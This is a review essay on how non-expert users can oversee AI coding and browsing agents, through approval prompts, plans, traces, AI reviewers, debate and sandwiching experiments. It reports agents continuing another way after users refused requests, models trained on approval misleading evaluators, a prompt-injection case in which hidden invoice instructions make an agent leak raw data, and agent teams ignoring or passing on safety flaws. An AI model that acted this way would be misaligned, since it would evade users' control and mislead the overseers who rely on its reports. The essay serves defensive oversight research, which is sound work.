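The most direct way for users to break the loop is to practice without the AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular exercises without AI, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer finds them. Planted errors also give reviewers feedback, which they don't get when a real defect goes unnoticed. These measures suit an employer who can pay for the time. Overseers need this practice most when the agent is most reliable, because they then have the fewest chances to correct it.

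The shop owner won't practise programming to check one website, so any learning has to come from working with the agent. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes a system of agents that teaches developers about a coding agent's changes, using that agent's reasoning. The teaching happens in a separate channel so that it doesn't interrupt their work. Some evidence suggests that the design of the help matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a trial in which unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered school students' later unaided scores, while a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

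If the owner learned once to try opening the customer records without logging in, they could use that test on every site they commission. But an agent that overlooked the login check may not teach it either, so the product's developer might have to.

To break the model's loop, the reward must depend on whether the work is sound. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, the models misled evaluators far less often. An imperfect measure of soundness can be enough. In the booking-site example, an automatic test that caught half of the silent defects would reduce approval of quick sites to 75 in 100, compared with 82.5 in 100 for careful ones. Training would then favour careful work even if shop owners did all the other rating.

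Where no such test exists, developers can compare a sample of users' approvals with independent measures, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Developers can also use scalable oversight methods, which aim to help people judge work they couldn't judge on their own. OpenAI has committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when tests with users look good. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating an output's consequences so that raters can judge it in hindsight. A rater would not approve the site after learning that strangers had copied the customer records, but would learn this only if the simulation included the leak.

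## Approval prompts, plans and activity logs

Better training could reduce defects, but users would still have to judge the work they receive, and they can judge it only from what the product shows them. Most agents show a plan before they start, approval prompts while they work, and a trace during and after the run. The table gives a hypothetical example of what the owner of the booking site would see at each point as the agent builds a site that leaves the customer records open.

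| Display | What the owner sees | What the owner has to judge | Why the owner misses the defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | "Build a page that lists the day's appointments" | Whether the steps are right and complete | No step mentions a login, and the owner doesn't expect one |
| Approval prompt | A request to run the command that publishes the site | Whether the action is safe, given everything the agent has done so far | The command is the same for a protected site and an open one |
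| Trace | Hundreds of entries, one of which creates the address that serves the records | Which entries matter | The entry looks as routine as the rest |

A web developer could catch the defect in the plan or the trace, but the owner could catch it only if the display supplied some of a developer's knowledge.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when an agent repeatedly asks for permission. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so reading one carefully usually delays the work without preventing any harm. By the time a harmful request arrives, the user is in the habit of clicking "allow". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't show that people click without reading, since most of the requests may deserve approval.

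Their own study, from October 2026, is more informative. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so alike.

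Practitioners mostly look for a few signs of danger rather than work out everything an action could do. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67% are less likely to approve something that doesn't fit the task. A non-expert can do part of this, because anyone can recognize "delete" as a warning. But judging whether an action fits the task takes some knowledge of how people normally do that task. Someone who has never built software, for example, can't tell whether a request to install an unfamiliar package is routine.

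Refusing a request doesn't always give the user control either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action, but users need to understand an approach to know whether to rule it out.

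Reviewing code carefully doesn't prevent approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% do, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't make up for this, because an action such as deleting data or reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

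Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't use more safeguards, and only 20% of the sample logged or audited what their agents did. Volunteers described their own habits, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results give no reason to expect that warning people about agents will make them read the prompts.

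Developers who inspect diffs (comparisons of the code before and after a change) were less likely to carelessly approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Diffs may help because they give developers something concrete to check, but only people who can read code can use them.

### Showing the consequence of an action

A request can also mislead someone who reads it closely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing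 in the request shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval screen should show in an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
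| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction word for word, followed by the combined effect of the agent's steps. In the invoice example, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The user decides whether this breaks the restriction, and can follow links to the log entries that support the statement.

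Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The consequence screen didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

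In ordinary use, far fewer than half of an agent's requests are likely to be unsafe. If 10 in every 1,000 were unsafe, and people decided as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions, block about 58 more legitimate ones, and take nearly five extra hours. Few people would read their thousandth request as closely as the volunteers read their twelfth, so a screen this demanding makes sense only for a small number of serious actions.

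Nobody measured the volunteers' expertise, but the task required little expertise. A person can see that raw rows aren't summary totals without knowing how the agent built the file. The screen is therefore promising for non-experts, provided they stated the right restriction at the start. If they never thought of one, they have nothing to compare the consequence on the screen with. The statements in the experiment were also always correct, but when Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would have to produce them, it missed about one violation in ten.

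Asking users to write their own rules in advance may not reduce the burden. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules participants wrote stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the approval prompts back.

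### Questions about the plan

Reviewing a plan takes less time than answering prompts all day, and it happens before the agent has done any damage. But a plan usually reads well, which can make it hard for a user to notice a wrong or missing step. One remedy is deliberate friction, which slows users down so that they think before they continue.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people recruited online. Each participant reviewed a plan and a draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Three of the five plans had an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, participants either went straight on or had to answer questions about the plan:

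- The assumption questions asked what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. Participants could pick from a list or write their own answer.
- The what-if questions asked which step was the most critical, and what would change if that step failed or were different.
- A further group answered both sets.

People who answered the assumption questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. This difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Answering both sets brought no clear benefit.

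A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the unadjusted figures. In the adjusted results, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. People also did better on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted result. A coding error that swapped correct and incorrect judgements would explain both reversals, but Ghosh and colleagues treat the results as correct. As it stands, the experiment is weak evidence that adding friction works better than adding none.

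It does suggest that the type of question matters. The list of possible assumptions gave participants an idea they might not have had, while the what-if questions required them to know which step was critical. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the worse one. The friction had no measurable effect on how demanding people found the tasks overall.

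A plan can also take the form of questions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant that asks the user yes-or-no questions before it writes any code. For a conference submission website, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and give an argument for each answer. It keeps the answers in a list that the user can edit, and turns each one into automatic tests of the finished code.

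In a study of 14 programmers, participants understood what their program did more accurately when they used Aporia than when they used an agent that wrote an ordinary plan. People in early trials felt overwhelmed when Aporia showed many questions at once, so the final version shows five at a time.

Some of these questions would suit a non-expert. A conference organiser who can't program still knows whether reviewers should be anonymous, and may not have thought to mention it. But every participant in the study could program, so it doesn't show whether people who can't would understand the questions or be able to use the tests. The user also depends on the assistant to raise the right issues. In the scenario Kasibatla and colleagues use to explain the tool, the user has to add a rule about administrators that Aporia never asked about.

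### Reading the trace

The trace contains the most evidence but is the hardest display to use. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better format in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent they studied, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

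In the first study, participants used the existing trace while the agent ran everyday errands. One errand was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right total. In another task, the log listed three items in a restaurant order. The participant believed it, although the cart on the restaurant's website held only two. Checking the cart would have taken a few seconds and required no expertise.

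The second study compared three summaries of finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so task difficulty may partly explain the ranking. But many participants who saw the flowchart also explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. If an agent visits the right website and looks for the right price but copies the wrong number, a summary of its steps will look the same as if it had copied the right one.

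For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a checklist to the trace. The checklist marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every entry to the relevant screenshot. Participants judged four answers with the checklist and four without it, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

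| | Original trace | With the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The checklist saved some time and may have prevented two false alarms, but participants caught no more errors with it. It also removed a useful warning, because participants felt about equally sure whether they accepted a wrong answer or a right one, whereas with the original trace they felt noticeably less sure when the answer they accepted was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly counted as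 met also got a tick.

With 12 participants, the true differences could be much larger or smaller. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which probably made the differences smaller. They could do this because finding a ticket price requires no special skill. A non-expert overseeing work on a database or a statistical model couldn't redo it and would have to rely more on the ticks.

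### Choices the agent made unasked

A shorter display could show only the decision that most needs the user's confirmation. Sun, Yan and colleagues tested how well language models can find that decision in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026). They used 100 real coding sessions in which a developer eventually objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data the developer wanted to keep. The models received only the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that needed confirmation.

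Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 when they read the raw record. Sun and colleagues then grouped the record into units, each linking the user's request to what the agent did and how it responded. This raised the scores of seven models, to a range of 0.28 to 0.52. A user who relied on such a tool would therefore miss many of the decisions that mattered.

The sessions also came from developers who had noticed a problem. A tool that learnt to predict their objections could still miss decisions that nobody questioned, and a non-expert most needs to hear about those. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this with a separate test, in which they changed programs' behaviour in ways that no existing test caught. The models missed many of those changes too. The paper includes five worked examples, but no experiment on whether people make better decisions with the tool.

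Google DeepMind researchers did test something similar with users in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026). They built Sidecar, a side panel that people can read while they wait for an agent. Its decision cards show choices the agent made that the user never specified. For a tool that helps friends plan a shared meal, a card might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Other cards suggest ideas to explore. Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or small web applications.

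With Sidecar, participants felt more involved in what the agent was doing (a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5) and spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. Six discovered an unwanted decision early enough to step in while the agent was still working. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished work was better, and five participants said that novelty had contributed to their interest.

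One designer with no coding background got little from some of the cards because they concerned an algorithm, and she had only wanted a sign-up list with menu suggestions. She would rather have known why the agent picked a font. In an earlier interview, another participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate what an agent was doing at all and said, "I basically trust it."

The designer's reaction is reasonable, since she delegated the code to avoid thinking about it. But some decisions in the code can hurt her. She might engage with a card that described the effect on her guests, such as how many dishes the tool would request for a party of 20, and showed the formula only on request.

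People often don't realise how much an agent has decided. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), people used a tool that exposed the AI's implicit choices, and several were surprised by how many the AI had made without telling them. One agreed with the final results but said the tool had revealed work they hadn't known the model was doing. But their surprise doesn't show that the tool helped them judge the choices better.

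*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Washington experiment from November 2026 that measured judgement directly. The paper starts with the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium visit for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, and the teacher checks it against the website and buys the tickets. Some of the children aren't residents, so the school has to pay a surcharge at the door. The teacher checked the agent's work well but didn't learn that residency affected the price, which a list of the paths the agent hadn't taken would have shown.

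The experiment used data analysis, where different defensible methods can lead to opposite conclusions. The 48 participants were novice analysts who knew some statistics but couldn't have worked out the range of possible analyses themselves. They estimated, for instance, whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, then saw either a single analysis or a chart of several and gave a new estimate. Experts had already established that all the analyses were defensible.

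In the single-analysis condition, participants always saw the lowest or the highest result. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who started at 0, saw a result of 10 and ended at 6 would score 0.6. A score of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely.

Participants who saw several analyses scored about 0.28 lower, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the range. They spent about 138 seconds longer on the material and found it harder. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three, so a short list may be enough. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely proposed a specific alternative of their own.

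This fits the earlier trial in which experts mostly adopted the agent's choices of method. People tend to accept the approach they are shown, but are less likely to when they also see alternatives. In Virk and Liu's small survey, however, listing alternative steps had mixed effects, perhaps because the lists didn't show how each alternative would change the result.

The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. A real agent won't always produce the most extreme result, though its user can't tell when it does. The experiment also used alternatives that experts had approved, but a product would have to generate its own and might leave out the one that matters. Every analysis was defensible, so the experiment shows only that people gave less weight to one debatable result. It didn't test whether they would catch a mistake.

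### Which displays suit a non-expert

The path maps have the best evidence for people who lack expertise, because the participants couldn't have produced the alternatives themselves and their estimates changed measurably, although they did have some training in statistics. The consequence screen has the next best evidence. Volunteers of unknown skill made better decisions with it than with an ordinary approval prompt, though perhaps not better than with a complete log. The assumption questions were also put to members of the public, but on writing tasks that most of them could judge without help.

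Aporia has been tested only with programmers, and the two surveys of approval habits covered people who work in software. The trace studies and the Sidecar study recruited staff of large technology companies, a few of whom couldn't code. In the trace studies, even people who were used to agents and understood the task missed nearly half of the wrong answers. There is little reason to expect a non-expert with a longer log to do better.

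The more promising displays give users a fact they can compare with something they already know, such as a rule they set or a price that depends on where a child lives. Users can ask for this without a special interface by telling the agent, before they accept its work, to list the choices it made without instructions, the main alternative to each, and what that alternative would change for the people affected. Nobody has tested how well this works for non-experts. Reading the list takes a few minutes, and it will leave out any choice the agent fails to identify.

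## Review by a second AI

An agent that lists its own choices will leave out whatever it failed to notice, but a second AI might notice it. An AI reviewer is a second AI that checks the agent's work and reports to the user. Some products also let a second AI block risky actions automatically, but the reviewers discussed here only advise. The owner of the booking site could give a reviewer the site's files and ask whether the site is safe to publish. If the reviewer reports that anyone can read the customer records at a certain address, the owner can check by opening that address.

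Review helps the owner because judging a flaw that someone has pointed out usually takes less skill than finding it. Much of the research on scalable oversight builds on this difference, mostly to improve the ratings used to train models. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

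### Four ways to review an agent's work

In the simplest form of review, the second AI reads the user's request and the finished work, then writes a critique listing the flaws it finds. The user decides which ones to send back to the agent. The wording matters because a non-expert can do nothing with "the appointments endpoint lacks authentication", but can check the claim that strangers can read customers' phone numbers at a particular web address.

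In a debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue before a human judge. For the booking site, it could work like this:

1. One AI argues that the site is safe to publish, and the other argues that it isn't.
2. Each reads the other's arguments and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The owner reads the exchange and decides who is right.

Supporters of debate expect a lie to be harder to defend than to refute. The second AI has a reason to search for the open database, and the first can't easily explain away a page of customers' names. But the owner might face two fluent technical arguments and pick the more confident one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore proposes that the AIs cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check.

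Developers can also train a model to give answers that a weaker checker can verify. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model writes solutions and a weaker one judges them. The developer knows the right answers during training and rewards the strong model for correct solutions that the weak one accepts. The weak model learns to reject wrong solutions, including ones written to fool it. Developers hope that people will also find such work easier to check. For example, an agent trained this way might put all of a site's access rules in one short file.

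People can make mistakes even on easy checks, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a correctly done check misses a false claim and how often the person does the check wrongly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, and a check done wrongly always passes the claim, a false claim survives one check 37% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) and three independent checks about 5% of the time. But an owner who misunderstands what "logged out" means will probably make the same mistake in all three.

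Finally, the reviewer can write and run tests. It lists what could go wrong with such a site, tests for each problem on a copy, and shows the user what happened. For example, it might request the day's appointments without logging in. If the reviewer has invented a flaw, the test will usually fail to reproduce it.

Such tests would help produce output that exposes a defect, which is the step where most participants in the programming experiment got stuck. But each passing test rules out only one route to the records, and the reviewer won't test for a problem it hasn't thought of.

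### Sandwiching

To test whether such oversight works, researchers need tasks that participants can't judge but experts can. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed experiments that became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts use the model and an oversight method to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. If non-experts can reach expert quality this way, the method might also work where no expert exists.

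Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician. One reader of the post compared this to a business owner who doesn't know the law drafting a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. The reader argued that although people have had this problem for centuries, an owner who was also a legal expert would still usually get a much better contract.

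Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind, using an answer key instead of the experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

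These results come from four people per task, who each answered 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues hired five people per task but excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, while the others scored 57%.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy can produce a higher score than either the person or the AI would get alone, without anyone detecting an error, but it is no use to a shop owner who knows nothing about databases.

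For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that lay people were unlikely to be able to answer, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, and the model got exactly three of them right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to it, but would have scored 75% by accepting every answer it gave.

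Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a detection rate of about 38%. But they answered incorrectly on roughly 18% of the questions the model got right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants got fewer questions right than if they had always accepted its answer. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may not have detected anything.

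### Critiques and debates before human judges

In other early work, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, each covering a particular topic within a short story, news article or encyclopedia article. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that larger models in that study were better critics, but their own output was also harder to criticise. Using a better model for both the agent and the reviewer therefore may not make the user any safer.

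*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes models trained to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. These critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but also invented some. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

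So the people in these teams contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, which required them to understand code. Specialists also rely on such knowledge when they praise AI reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and one commented that AI is good at reviewing code and finding bugs. A shop owner who receives a list of bugs can't judge whether the AI is good at finding them.

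Debate could help by having a second AI do the sorting. The first experiments mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, which resembles the position of someone who can't read code. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that, in this setting, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that training or selecting debaters to be persuasive made the judges more accurate. But when there was only one advocate, judges agreed more often with a stronger one, which made them less accurate because it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

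The largest recent study with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), with 507 participants. The questions were about little-known science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only funded early research. The researchers made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a single AI advocate, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advocates.

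| | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 38 of 92 (41%) | 53 of 92 (58%) |
| Single advocate | 41 of 80 (51%) | 39 of 80 (49%) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Debate clearly improved people's answers, but a coin flip would have been right half the time, and with 92 people the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The 9-point difference between the final scores could also be due to chance. An accuracy of 58% would be far too low for deciding whether to publish a site with customers' data.

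Two further results are more encouraging. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so their confidence was informative, unlike in the programming experiment. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. This method needs several people, so an office could use it but a shop owner deciding alone couldn't.

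Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI is risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

### Evidence or a verdict

A reviewer can show the user its conclusion, the evidence behind it, or both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared these options on a fact-checking task. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

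The checker was right about 88% of the sentences and individual people were right about 75%, but people did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where it was least sure. Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of the checker's output for these sentences. People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the checker's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

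Other participants also saw the reasoning and the verdict. Their accuracy rose to 86% when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. This overreliance cancelled the benefit, even though the participants had read several warnings that the checker could be mistaken.

Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's confident verdicts and settled the rest by a majority vote of people who were shown evidence. This combination reached 91.3%, better than the checker or the people alone. But once people from the same pool had become more practised, the quoted evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than no help.

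Quotations work as evidence because anyone can read them. The equivalent for the booking site would be a screenshot showing the customer records in a browser that isn't logged in. An extract from the server's code would also be evidence, but the owner couldn't use it.

People benefit less when the subject is too hard for them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure, along with its two most likely answers and an explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. People improved by 17 points when the model's suggestions were right. The 5-point improvement when they were wrong could be chance. Across the wider set of questions, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%.

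Results from legal work are better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people with an AI assistant checked requirements for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who never responded to a claim. They generally did better than either unassisted people or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some. Judging one requirement at a time may have helped. A reviewer could similarly divide up the booking site, asking the owner separately about who can see names, who can cancel a booking and who can change prices.

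### Studies closer to agent work

Few studies have given non-experts an AI review of an agent's finished work and measured whether it helped them judge that work. The experiments above mostly used questions with two or a few possible answers, one of which was right. A website built by an agent can have many flaws or none, and its owner has no list of possible answers to choose from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, says it is too early to rank debate and related methods for agents in real use.

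*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the shop owner's case. It applies sandwiching to people who want a website but can't program. Its system asks them questions before the work begins, but doesn't review the work afterwards. The system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions, and for each one the user can choose or rank options, or answer "don't care" or "don't know". It adjusts its remaining questions based on the answers, then writes a requirements document for the coding agent.

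An AI model wrote a description of what each of 37 real websites does, and the researchers treated each description as the user's requirements. They then measured what share of those requirements each method recovered from a one-line request.

| Model writing the document | Coding agent without questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
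| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The tree did best with every model, though only barely with Claude. However, the user in this comparison was played by another AI model that had been given the complete description of the site, which a real shop owner would not have in mind. The documents also left out low-level technical details, so a site could meet every requirement and still have an open database. The method is better suited to finding out what users want than to protecting them from defects they have never heard of.

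### Alarms that the user cannot sort

An AI reviewer can report invented flaws along with real ones, and a non-expert who can't tell them apart has to act on all of them or guess which are real. Users may be tempted to overlook this drawback because the reviewer costs little to run.

Suppose 10 of every 100 booking sites have a serious error. An AI reviewer reports 70% of these errors, but also reports a serious flaw in 20% of the sound sites. For every 100 sites, it will report 25 flaws, 18 of them false. An owner who asks the agent to fix each reported flaw will usually pay for unnecessary work, and each change could introduce a new defect. An owner who has seen three false alarms may also ignore the fourth report.

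A clean report is some evidence that the owner's site has no serious error, but weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the 75 sites that the reviewer passes still have one, so the risk of a serious error falls from 10% to 4%.

Asking the reviewer to demonstrate each flaw would remove many false alarms, since it can't take a real screenshot of exposed records if the records are protected. It could still fake a screenshot or misread what it sees, so the owner should repeat the steps in their own browser. This check works for a web page left open to the public, but not for a flaw that appears only when two customers book at the same instant, or one that takes special software to exploit.

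### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A second AI reviewer helps most when it catches the errors that the user misses. The share of errors that both miss is the user's miss rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on the errors the user missed. The beginners in the programming experiment missed about 83% of silent defects. If a reviewer misses 30% of defects, whether or not the user caught them, both will miss about 25% (0.83 × 0.3).

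But the reviewer may have learnt from much the same data as the agent and have the same idea of what a finished website includes. If the reviewer misses 60% of this agent's errors, the reviewer and the user together miss about 50%. Testing the reviewer on bugs from other programs would not reveal this problem, because it would show a miss rate of only 30%. The user's own check adds little at either miss rate, and adds nothing if the user skips it because the reviewer found no errors.

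Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. Experiments by Carro and colleagues with panels of AI judges give some evidence on whether using a variety of models helps. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 got no better by discussing a debate (51% right before and 48% after), while panels drawn from several companies' models improved from 58% to 64%. Among the copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, but the reverse was true in the mixed panels.

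The mixed panels also received different personas, and the researchers told some judges in every panel to hold false beliefs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to code review. It is still a reason for users to choose a reviewer from a different company than the agent's. At the least, the reviewer should work from the user's request and the files, without seeing the agent's explanation of why its work is sound.

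Research on AI reviewers can have the same weakness. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied how Claude 5.5 models review code changes that look plausible but are wrong. For one of the study's questions, the models under test helped write the reference answers and classify the reviews, and no person checked the classifications. If these models share a blind spot, that part of the study could miss it. One of the researchers also develops the tool that prompted the study.

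Better models may not solve the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who tested four kinds of oversight in games between AI systems. All four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

### Reviewers without responsibility for the whole

A reviewer may also see a problem and leave it to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

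The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, and only about one with Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried adding a separate reviewer for each coder, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review their work. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but none reliably closed the gap.

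The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents in teams less often ran the complete program on real data and, when they did notice that it would miss patients, more often ignored the problem, justified it or passed it on. These differences accounted for most of the gap in the sepsis task but explained less in a second task, building a news recommender.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

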